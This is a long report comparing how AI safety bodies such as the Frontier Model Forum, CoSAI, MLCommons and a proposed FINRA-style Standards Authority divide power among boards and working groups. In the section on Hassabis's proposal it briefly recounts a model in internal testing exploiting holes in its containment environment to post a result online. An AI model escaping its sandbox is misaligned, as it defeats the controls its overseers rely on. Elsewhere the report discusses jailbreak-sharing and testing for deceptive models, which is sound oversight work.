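# Advisory boards, governing boards and working groups in AI safety bodies: design choices and accountability

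## How AI safety bodies divide power among boards and working groups

AI safety bodies are organisations that write standards, run tests, share information about risks or set rules for the companies that build AI systems. They include industry associations, charities, standards committees and government consortia. Most divide their work among a governing board, an advisory board and working groups. The governing board, also called the executive board, operating board or board of directors, makes the binding decisions on budget, staff, membership and policy. The advisory board advises the governing board, which may ignore the advice unless the charter says otherwise. Working groups of members or experts draft standards, tests or guidance for another part of the organisation to approve.

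In July 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, planned to set up an advisory board, a working group and an executive board. The advisory board would help guide strategy, while the other two would settle the charter, governance and funding. Titles can mislead, so it is safer to look at what a body can decide. For example, the AI Alliance, a network of organisations that develop open AI software, has a "steering committee" that it describes as an advisory and oversight body that stays out of day-to-day project decisions.

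### A testing standard from proposal to publication

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, is drafting a standard for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is fit for its intended use. Testing is one of two topics NIST chose for a pilot project, begun in March 2025, on "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it writes with public input and then passes to private standards bodies. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the steps as topic, outline, draft and submission. ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation* (2025) adds that NIST revises the draft through several rounds of comment before submitting it. A task group in NIST's AI Consortium, whose member organisations sign research agreements with the agency, is working on the testing draft. Progress has been slow, and the first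 zero draft, on the documentation of AI systems, came out in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

Once NIST hands over the testing draft, the private body that takes it on decides whether to adopt it. OASIS, a nonprofit that hosts technical standards projects, has unusually explicit rules for this stage, so suppose the draft goes there.

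Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), anyone may comment on the text, but only people who have signed a licence agreement may contribute substantial passages. Those who represent a company also need its signature. Editors, known as maintainers, accept or reject each change. A technical steering committee advises the project's governing board, which may consult it about approving a specification but may not delegate the approval.

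When the board, or a consensus of contributors, thinks the text is ready, the editors designate it as a separate version. The board gives contributors at least fourteen days' notice, then approves it as a draft specification. Final approval requires another fourteen days' notice, a check by OASIS that the document conforms to the rules, and a special majority in a ballot open for at least a week. OASIS then announces the result and publishes the specification in its library. To become a full OASIS Standard, the text needs three statements of use and a further public review.

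The people who write the test do not release it, but the board that releases it also appoints the editors, as OASIS explains in its handbook, and can remove them.

A working group can also supply material for another organisation's standard. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, has a working group on AI risk whose methods inform work at ISO, the international standards organisation. Experts can join the MLCommons group without going through their national standards body, as they must to take part in ISO directly.

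### Who holds which power

Decision rights are the powers to decide these steps and the rules on who holds each power. Eight of these rights recur across AI safety bodies.

- The governing board usually sets the agenda. In NIST's consortium the agency does.
- Working groups do the drafting. In a body with a large professional staff, the staff may do it instead.
- The governing board votes on the final text. At the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which writes standards for smart-home devices, the board has final approval over all standards and also forms and oversees the working groups, according to CSA (2023).
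- A veto from outside exists mainly where a public agency supervises the body. In a private association there is often nobody to exercise one.
- Members or sponsors appoint or elect the governing board. The board then appoints chairs, editors and advisers.
- Removal tends to follow appointment. An OASIS sponsor can replace its own representative on a project's board by written notice, because the seat belongs to the sponsor and not to the person.
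- The governing board controls the budget, sometimes subject to a supervisor's approval.
- The governing board decides on publication, and staff carry it out. NIST keeps a tighter hold: NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limit what members may say publicly about the consortium to a fixed passage, and members must send any op-ed to the agency for clearance.

An advisory board normally holds none of the eight. At most it has a right to be consulted, or to publish its own advice.

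Control of the agenda deserves more attention, because people can vote only on tests that come up for discussion. The founding sponsors of an OASIS project, whose dues must pass a minimum threshold, write a charter with a binding scope of work. The board can later clarify or narrow that scope but cannot widen it. If the sponsors leave a risk out of the charter, that project's standards can therefore never cover it, even if contributors later think they should.

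### Legal forms and directors' duties

Two common legal forms are named after sections of the US tax code. A 501(c)(6) is a trade association, which promotes its members' common business interests and may lobby for them. A 501(c)(3) is a charity, which must serve a public purpose and faces limits on lobbying. The AI Alliance has one of each. Its charity coordinates research, distributes software and data, and educates people about AI, while its trade association handles policy lobbying and commercial standards. The Frontier Model Forum is also a 501(c)(6), but it states that it does not lobby.

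Directors of charities and trade associations generally owe duties of care and loyalty to the organisation itself, not to the employer who put them on its board. In a charity, this means loyalty to the charitable purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court over a breach. In a trade association, the same duty protects the public less, because the association's purpose is its members' shared interest. A director who serves that interest may have to act against one company, but will seldom have to act against the industry as a whole.

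A consortium formed by contract may have no directors. Members of NIST's consortium are bound by the research agreements they signed, and the officials who run it answer to the government. Projects inside a larger nonprofit fall between this arrangement and an independent organization with its own directors. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group on AI security, has its own governing board but operates as an OASIS project under OASIS's rules.

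Legislation creates a statutory committee and sets its remit. Its members serve the public authority they advise. In the United States, members who sit as individual experts are generally subject to federal ethics rules, while those who sit as representatives of an industry may speak for it openly. The committee only makes recommendations to the officials who decide, unless the statute gives it more power.

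The self-regulatory organisation has the most power of the five. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) defines it as a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government agency's supervision. The standard example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers must join, the industry funds it, and the SEC can add to or delete from its rules. FINRA's directors owe their duties to FINRA, as in any corporation, but FINRA is legally required to enforce the rules, and the SEC can hold it to that.

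### Eight bodies compared

The price of a vote varies widely. The Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared software for AI agents, caps its top "Platinum" tier at eight members and charges each $370,000, or $350,000 if it already belongs to the parent Linux Foundation. Associate members get no vote and no board seat. Each Platinum member also has a representative on the technical committee, according to Nalley (2026) in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. At MLCommons, voting members elect the board and can stand for it, according to *Join Our Community*. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists a fee of $90,000 a year for large companies, which get a vote, and for large non-profits and government agencies, which don't. Academics can vote without paying a fee.

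The bylaws of the Partnership on AI, a charity that brings companies together with civil society and universities, require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors. According to its *Transparency and Governance*, these directors approve the overall strategy but do not decide the conclusions of individual projects. In CoSAI, organisations gain representation on the governing board and the steering committee by becoming sponsors, though CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* invites anyone to contribute to the drafting.

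The table includes FINRA because people who want a self-regulator for AI in the United States have taken it as their model. Lawfare reports that FINRA's budget is $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's.

| Body and legal form | Who governs | Who advises | Who drafts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, trade association | Operating board of member companies' representatives | No advisory board in its published governance summary | Staff, with member companies' experts | Member companies |
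| Partnership on AI, charity | Board with equal company and non-profit seats | Partner organisations | Staff and partners | Foundations and companies, through gifts with no project attached |
| NIST AI Consortium, contractual | NIST | Member organisations | Six task groups | NIST; members contribute expertise, products, data or models |
| CoSAI, project within OASIS | Board of sponsors' representatives, plus an expert from the steering committee | Technical steering committee | Open workstreams, with appointed editors | Sponsors |
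| AI Alliance, charity and trade association | Two linked boards | Steering committee | Project leaders and collaborators | Members and sponsors |
| Agentic AI Foundation, project within the Linux Foundation | Board with Platinum and Gold members' representatives | Technical committee, which also reviews new projects | Seven working groups | Members, by tier |
| MLCommons, member consortium | Board elected by voting members | Advisory board open to academic members | Working groups, some open to everyone | Members, by type and size |
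| FINRA, self-regulatory organisation | 12 public and 10 industry governors, under the SEC | Advisory committees | Staff | Brokers, through compulsory fees |

### The accountability problem

A body can hold a company to account only if it can reach a finding that harms the company's interests, enforce that finding, and keep operating afterwards. The companies it scrutinises can prevent this in up to four ways. They may appoint its governing board, fund it, supply the experts who write and run the tests, and control the evidence, which for AI means the models.

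In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise several concerns about the current proposals for an AI version of FINRA. They compare industry funding to the way credit-rating agencies were funded before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated. Expertise in testing the most advanced models has moved to the private sector. Companies also decide, release by release, whether to give outside evaluators access, and they require non-disclosure agreements, so even an independent evaluator is "free to evaluate only what it is allowed to see".

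Changing only one part of a safety body's design may achieve little. A board of outsiders cannot judge a model that the developer withholds, and guaranteed access does not help much if the only people able to interpret the results hope to work for the developer. There is still a reason to involve companies because, as Thomas argues, people inside an industry can write technical rules faster and more expertly than a government agency can. A body that excluded companies entirely would be independent but might well write bad tests.

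Conflict of interest and capture are different problems, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A conflict of interest arises from a person's position. A director who owes loyalty to a standards body and draws a salary from a company subject to its standards has one, even if every vote that director casts is scrupulous. Capture affects the whole body, which was created to check an industry but serves that industry's interests instead.

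Conflicts of interest and capture can occur separately. A board of conflicted directors may still pass a rule that hurts them all, perhaps because each expects it to hurt a competitor more. A body can also become captured even if no board member has a disqualifying tie, because its staff learned everything they know from the companies or because it sees only the evidence that companies choose to show.

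Disclosure, recusal and rules on who counts as an independent director address conflicts of interest. FINRA, for instance, requires that a public governor have no material business relationship with an industry member. Capture is harder to detect, because it shows in a pattern of decisions over years, and harder to fix, because the remedy may have to come from outside the body. The term also does not fit every body in the table. A trade association is meant to advance its members' interests, so "capture" applies only if the association also presents itself as a check on them.

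Proposals differ on who should govern AI safety bodies. Some would let the companies run the body, since they have the knowledge and the models. Others want a self-regulator with independent directors. Thomas would put independents in the majority. Google DeepMind chief executive Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asks only for a board that "includes" independent experts, but Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he, too, envisions an independent majority. A third group would divide the board among companies, civil society and academics, and a fourth would leave decisions to public bodies that companies advise but do not govern. The disagreement comes down to five questions: who should hold the board seats, whether an advisory board can change what the governing board decides, who writes the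 rules in the working groups, whether industry money and control of access decide the outcome anyway, and who can overrule or punish the body.

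## The case for bodies run by the companies themselves

In a member-run body, the members supply the governing board. The main reason to set up an AI safety body this way is that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, know things about those models that outsiders cannot easily learn. Their staff have trained the models, watched how customers and criminals use them, and tried to break their safeguards.

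In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on who should see the results when a company tests whether its model could help someone misuse biology. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the brief separates information that can be public from information that should be shared only with trusted experts or kept private. The people who ran a test are well placed to judge which results would help an attacker. But they also work for the company that a bad result would embarrass, so outsiders will struggle to tell whether it is withholding a result for safety or to protect its reputation.

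Companies gain by warning each other about incidents, because a trick that gets past one company's safeguards may well work on a rival's model. But sharing takes trust. A company that warns its competitors admits a weakness, may reveal trade secrets, and may break antitrust law, which limits what competitors can tell one another. If it tells a government agency instead, the information may end up in public records. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), told a US House subcommittee that companies need clearer guidance on both problems. Supporters of member-run bodies conclude that companies will report more to an organisation they control than to one that can fine them.

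Some critics accept part of the case for company-run bodies. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) that companies need "a safe space to test, experiment and share best practices". But she insisted that any governance body be independent of them.

Companies can also move faster than a legislature, since they need only each other's agreement. Meserole argued that building on trusted relationships would be quicker than creating new institutions. The Forum's record on speed is mixed. It published its first brief three months after its launch, but its members took twenty months to sign an agreement on sharing information. They spent about a year of that time settling the agreement's scope and legal protections.

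Finally, all developers suffer if one of them causes a disaster. Voters and lawmakers would be unlikely to blame only the company responsible, so its competitors could expect new restrictions and nervous customers. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to care about the safety of the others. It has a weaker reason to care about its own, because it keeps all the money it saves by skipping a test but shares the added risk with everyone else. This gives companies a motive to make rules for each other, but they would still need a way to enforce them.

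### How the Frontier Model Forum works

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the same six companies were still its members when Meserole testified in June 2026. All six are American, so the Forum includes no Chinese developers.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely used for at least a year. This definition is deliberately broader than the state of the art, so companies slightly behind the leaders can qualify.

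The Forum's *Membership* page sets out the other conditions. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must have a review process that can delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. It must also commit, for at least three years, to taking part in the Forum's activities and helping to pay for them. If that term applied to the founders from the start, theirs ended in July 2026.

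Each member of the Forum appoints one director. In the December 2025 annual report, four of the six directors have job titles in policy or public affairs, such as OpenAI's head of national security policy. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director at Amazon's cloud business. The technical knowledge that justifies this design therefore probably comes more from the experts in the Forum's working groups than from its board.

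According to its tax filing, reproduced on the website Siviq, the Forum collected $2 million in dues and spent $1.03 million in its first year (July 2023 to June 2024), including $202,000 on lawyers. Each director spent about an hour a week on its work. The Forum had a conflict-of-interest policy with annual disclosures, but no outside audit of its accounts and no whistleblower policy, which is perhaps unsurprising since it had only just hired its first staff.

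The same filing counts four of the five voting board members as independent. On this tax form, independence depends on a director's financial ties to the nonprofit itself, so employees of the member companies can qualify. The fifth was presumably Meserole, who was paid by the Forum and was the only director who did not work for an AI company.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that its revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, and that the share of its spending that went to programmes rose from 55% to 61%. The revenue totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000 per company, paid by four members in 2024 and six in 2025. FINRA, the self-regulator for American brokers, has a budget more than 400 times as large. On $3 million a year, the Forum could not do much testing of its members' models even if they wanted it to.

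The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it responds to government requests for comment, including one on NIST's outline of the testing standard. US lobbying-disclosure law generally exempts such comments, as well as testimony to Congress, but they can be hard to distinguish from lobbying. Meserole promised the subcommittee not to advocate specific policy measures, then urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, rather than create new ones. The Forum's members remain free to lobby for themselves.

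### What the Forum has produced

The Forum's *Updates* page lists five workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security and Frontier Frameworks. Its *Publications* list shows 18 issue briefs and five technical reports published by the end of July 2026. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research.

Much of this work concerns frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, the thresholds that would concern it, and the safeguards it will add once a model crosses a threshold. Every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It is hard to know how much credit the Forum deserves, because all six companies had also promised governments such frameworks in connection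 with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

Forum membership seems to make little difference to how open a company is. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, placed the five Forum members it covered in the middle of its ranking. The paper suggests that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored above the average. That may only mean that more open companies were readier to sign, but these results don't support the idea that a club of developers makes its members more open.

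The information-sharing agreement, signed in March 2025, is the Frontier Model Forum's most distinctive achievement. It covers vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (methods for bypassing a model's safeguards); threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary and, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, limited to member companies. By February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The update gives no figures for how much they shared or how quickly anyone acted on the information.

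This is decent evidence for the trust argument, since rival companies shared sensitive material that they might have withheld. It is weaker evidence that the public benefits from that trust. The Forum's mandate includes sharing information with governments and civil society, but the companies built a channel among themselves first, and Meserole told Congress that policymakers' awareness of how fast AI's cyber capabilities were growing had been "relatively low".

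Late in 2026 the Forum released a method for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. Assessors score how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. With a common scale, a company can fix the worst problems first and compare its findings with those of others. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum plans to review them "in consultation with our members", and the members still decide which comments to accept. The expertise argument is most convincing here, because few outsiders have seen enough jailbreaks to build such a scale.

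### Board seats by fee tier

The Forum gives each member one director. Another common design ties board seats to the size of the membership fee. At the Agentic AI Foundation, the eight Platinum members each have a guaranteed seat on the governing board and influence over strategy, the budget and the approval of new projects. The foundation's *Members* page now lists that tier as unavailable, so a newcomer cannot buy a guaranteed seat.

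The next tier, Gold, costs $220,000 a year, or $200,000 for companies already in the parent Linux Foundation. For companies new to the Linux Foundation, Silver ranges from $10,000 for those with fewer than 100 employees to $95,000 for those with 5,000 or more. The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members in February 2026, when it appointed an executive of Amazon's cloud business as chair of the board, according to TelcoNews' *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports 4 new Gold, 27 new Silver and 12 new Associate members that May. The original eight members keep the guaranteed seats regardless of how many others join.

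CoSAI, the industry group on AI security, is cheaper to join. Its *Join Us* page lists $70,000 a year for Premier sponsors and between $2,600 and $31,500 for general sponsors, depending on headcount. Its board can also make exceptions, and in March 2025 it voted unanimously to offer OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, a seat on its technical steering committee. OWASP would be the committee's first non-sponsor, according to *CosAI welcomes OWASP!* (van der Veer, 2025). The offer did not include a seat on the governing board, which approves specifications. Approval requires a special majority, which OASIS's rules define as at least two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against. A group of sponsors with slightly more than a quarter of the votes can therefore block a specification.

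Fee tiers bring in steady money, let small companies take part cheaply, and usually let a company join without first convincing its rivals that it deserves to. But the tiers do not test whether an applicant is careful, which the Forum's criteria are at least meant to do.

The design also suits some kinds of standard better than others. A company that ignores a shared protocol for connecting AI agents to other software makes its own product less useful, but it saves time and money by ignoring a safety test. Consortia with paid seats have a good record on technical compatibility, where members mostly benefit from complying, but that record is little evidence of how they would handle rules that members would rather not follow.

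### Joining, leaving and staying out

A member-run body has the most influence over a company just before it joins. To join the Forum, Amazon and Meta had to show a track record of building safety measures into their development process. A company that wants to join must also publish its risk guidelines and set up a process that could stop a release. The admission rule is useful if the company would not otherwise have done these things.

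The Forum's rules have less force once a company has joined. Its published criteria cover entry and do not mention suspension or expulsion. If its bylaws do allow expulsion, and one of the six members ignored a practice that the other five had adopted, the five could expel it, which would cause it some embarrassment. But the Forum would lose perhaps a sixth of its income and whatever it had been learning about that company's models. The expelled company would stop receiving warnings about jailbreaks and attackers, which would make its models more dangerous for everyone. It might also sue the other five for organising a boycott, since they are its competitors. Suspension would have the same drawbacks for a shorter time.

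Expulsion would be a serious threat if membership were worth more, for instance if governments or large customers refused to buy from non-members. The Forum plans a pilot to share information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This is plainly sensible for safety, but it would make membership worth slightly less, because a company could get one of the main benefits without meeting the conditions.

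A company can also weaken the rules without leaving. If a proposed standard would burden one important member far more than the rest, that member can let the others know it may not renew its membership. The others must then choose between a strict standard that binds them but not their competitor and a looser one that everybody accepts. They will often choose the looser one, and may do so in good faith, because a standard that covers all the large developers can prevent more harm than a better one that covers half of them.

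Other companies never join, or they set up a body they like better. ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* pointed out that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI were all missing from the AI Alliance when Meta and IBM launched it in December 2023. Meta joined the Forum five months later, but a voluntary body cannot make a developer join, even the one that most worries its members.

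### A forum or a regulator

Critics object that a body like this has no power over its members and no agreed way to tell whether it is working. In 2023 Marketplace described the Forum as the companies' "own regulatory body" and said it had not yet set concrete targets. Chowdhury thought it odd to treat the companies that build the models as the best judges of the models' harms, and compared this to "asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change".

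The Forum reports how many dollars it has allocated, which briefs it has published and which agreements its members have signed. But a sceptic would want to know how many vulnerabilities members reported, how long other members took to fix them, and whether any company ever delayed a release because of something it learned through the Forum. The jailbreak scale is a partial exception, since the Forum plans to check whether different assessors give similar ratings and whether the ratings match real differences in risk.

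Defenders reply that the Forum was never meant to be a regulator, so it should not be faulted for not punishing its members. Its founders described it as "one vehicle" for discussion and action across companies, and promised to support government efforts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates the exchange of warnings from incident reporting, in which companies typically report to an authority after something has gone wrong. The paper argues that a single system for both could be too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight.

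That is a good defence of the Forum, but it gives up a large part of the case for member-run bodies. Knowledge, trust and speed are reasons for developers to have a place to share warnings and work out methods together, but they don't show that the Forum can do a regulator's job or that governments can put off creating a regulator because the Forum exists. Three of the Forum's founders may have reached a similar view. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they plan a separate self-regulator modelled on FINRA.

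## The case for a self-regulator with independent directors

Supporters of this design want industry to fund a body that tests frontier models and sets standards, and to supply much of its staff, without controlling it. Most of the directors would have no ties to the companies, and a public agency would supervise the body.

Suppose a developer submits a model that turns out to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. In a member-run body, the directors deciding how to respond would be employees of that developer and its competitors. In a self-regulator, the body's own staff would run the test, directors with no job or shares at stake would vote on the result, and the agency could intervene if they were too lenient. If the law also barred developers from selling models that failed, the company could not avoid the decision by resigning its membership.

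Independent directors may be timid, so they need an agency to back them, and the agency may know little about AI, so it needs the self-regulator's staff. In the second half of 2026, politicians and companies took up parts of this design but mostly left out the binding ones.

### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known version of this case is in an essay Hassabis published on 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a standards body, either as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA or as a public-private partnership under federal oversight. He does not name the agency that would oversee it.

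The board in Hassabis's essay would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he doesn't say how many of each. He mentions an independent majority only in his interview with Axios, where he described Turing Award winners and other experts sitting alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. The written proposal therefore lacks the feature that most distinguishes his body from a trade association. He also doesn't say who would appoint the experts or how long they must have been out of the industry. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until 2023 and Yann LeCun for Meta until 2025. A strict rule on past employment would exclude many of the people best able to judge a test, but a lax one could fill the majority with the companies' former employees.

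Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to compete with AI companies for researchers and buy enough computing power to test models on a large scale. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that the director of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, had resigned after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because that person had worked at Anthropic, so public agencies have trouble finding independent experts too.

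A model would count as "frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that the body would choose and keep up to date. This would apply regardless of the developer's nationality or whether the model was open or closed. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Whoever chooses the benchmarks decides which companies the rules cover, so it matters who sits on the board.

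The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on tests related to national security. It would at first write the tests in consultation with developers, then later build secret tests of its own so that developers could not tune their models to the questions. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about once a quarter.

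In the first phase, developers would voluntarily share each model "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as "at least" 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule because it would guarantee the testers time to work. A 30-day maximum protects the company's release date, and a company could comply by handing over a model on Monday and releasing it that Friday.

Timing a review by a model's release date also misses some of the danger, which can arise earlier. Kahn recounts how a model that OpenAI was testing internally spent an hour finding and exploiting holes in the closed environment meant to contain it, because it had instructions to post a result online. OpenAI paused the model and built new safeguards. A review shortly before public release might have come too late, since the model was already misbehaving inside the company. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of three bills described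 in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would instead have government evaluators test models before companies deploy them, even internally.

Testing would be voluntary at first. Hassabis writes that formal rules could quickly follow once the testing had proved "effective and robust", and a frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. He gives no date and does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough. The companies would have an obvious interest in finding that they were not. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 award with Hinton and LeCun and is now scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, criticised the voluntary start. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic argument for it but insisted that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Bengio also wanted independent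 auditors to check whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis would even let the body coordinate a slowdown in AI development if the risks became serious enough. This power most needs a public supervisor, because competitors who agreed among themselves to hold back their products could expect an antitrust suit, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the aim was safety or protecting profits.

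### Why companies would ask for a regulator

In June 2026 the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. According to Axios, the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. A published test with a 30-day limit looks preferable to that.

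This is probably the best argument that companies would cooperate, because it does not rely on their goodwill. They would accept a watchdog to get rules they could plan around. But it also implies that their enthusiasm would fade if the government stopped threatening them.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, endorsed the idea. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful", which is weaker than an endorsement. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI and generally an opponent of tech regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. Amodei and Hassabis agreed that the government should be able to stop a release, but disagreed about who should run the tests and make the decision.

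Critics pointed to FINRA's own record. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's repeated complaint that FINRA favours the brokers who fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting looked at the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokers "restricted". It found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA had not applied it to any of them.

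SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers. Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss, since he ran the department he was criticising. FINRA already has a majority of public governors, compulsory membership and a federal supervisor. Hassabis's body would have these only in its finished form. If critics are right that FINRA is still too lenient, those safeguards are not enough. FINRA's defenders could fairly ask whether brokers would behave better under an agency enforcing the rules with far less money and staff.

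### The plan for a body under the SEC

Within a week of the essay, Kahn cited a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering such a self-regulator. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC would supervise the new body, as it supervises FINRA.

Kahn justifies choosing the SEC by saying that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulators and oversee them. That overlooks the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises a similar body for futures traders. Neither agency specialises in AI, and the SEC's authority concerns securities. To make AI developers join and obey, the government would very likely need a new law, which would have to respect the constitutional limits on giving public power to a private organisation. An executive order could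 at most have started the voluntary phase.

The White House drafted an order, but it stalled, which Stan attributes to a lack of support inside the administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the American news site The Information, adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new rules. Both accounts may be true. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

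### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on such a body, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead "without government oversight". They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

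The companies want the Authority to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. This would be useful because companies have often worded those promises so loosely that their meaning can be disputed later.

In late September, the working group planning the Authority had still not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. 李 reports that some members doubted CAISI had the resources to do this and wanted to add tests of their own, but the Authority and CAISI had not agreed how to divide the work. The founders also had not settled the membership rules or, as Stan notes, the Authority's enforcement powers. Without a law or a supervising agency, the Authority could presumably do little more than publish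 a bad result, withdraw a certificate or expel a member, and the Frontier Model Forum's experience suggests that expelling a member would be awkward.

The candidates to lead it have varied backgrounds. For chief executive, chair and science adviser, the working group discussed these people, among others:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI policy
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
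- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models
- Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The group had not approached all of them, and some may no longer have been under consideration. Barnes and Christiano, whose expertise is not in doubt, were possible science advisers. But Christiano sits on the board of a foundation that is part of OpenAI's governance, so a strict independence rule would probably keep Christiano off the public side of a board. As an adviser, Christiano might not have to meet such a rule.

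A working group set up by three developers was choosing the people who would judge those developers. Even an honest chief executive would know who had offered the job and who could decide whether to renew it. The companies could have an outside committee nominate candidates, publish the selection criteria and give directors fixed terms, but the reports from September mention no such arrangement. They also give no figures for the make-up of the board, so it is unclear whether the companies' plan kept the independent majority that Hassabis described in his interview.

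Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, accused the leading companies of building a "cartel". The worry is reasonable, because three of the market's strongest competitors would help decide which models count as frontier models, what tests they must pass and which auditors may check them. They could choose tests that suit their own methods, or make compliance so expensive that only large companies could afford it. 李 reports a similar fear that open-source developers might find it hard to take part in writing the standards.

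However, the first effects would fall mainly on the founders. The Authority was not expected to evaluate Meta or most open-source developers in its first round, although it could do so if their models reached the threshold. A cartel would not usually begin by burdening its own members and exempting their rivals. The danger would grow later if large customers, insurers or governments began to require the Authority's certificate. A company left out of the early decisions would then have to follow rules that its competitors had written.

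Supporters can answer Cohere much more easily if they defend the original design. Under that design, an independent majority would stop the founders from outvoting everyone else, open-source representatives would be included, and a federal agency could strike down a rule that served only to keep competitors out. The Authority's founders have given up federal review and, as far as outsiders can tell, have not yet committed to the other two safeguards.

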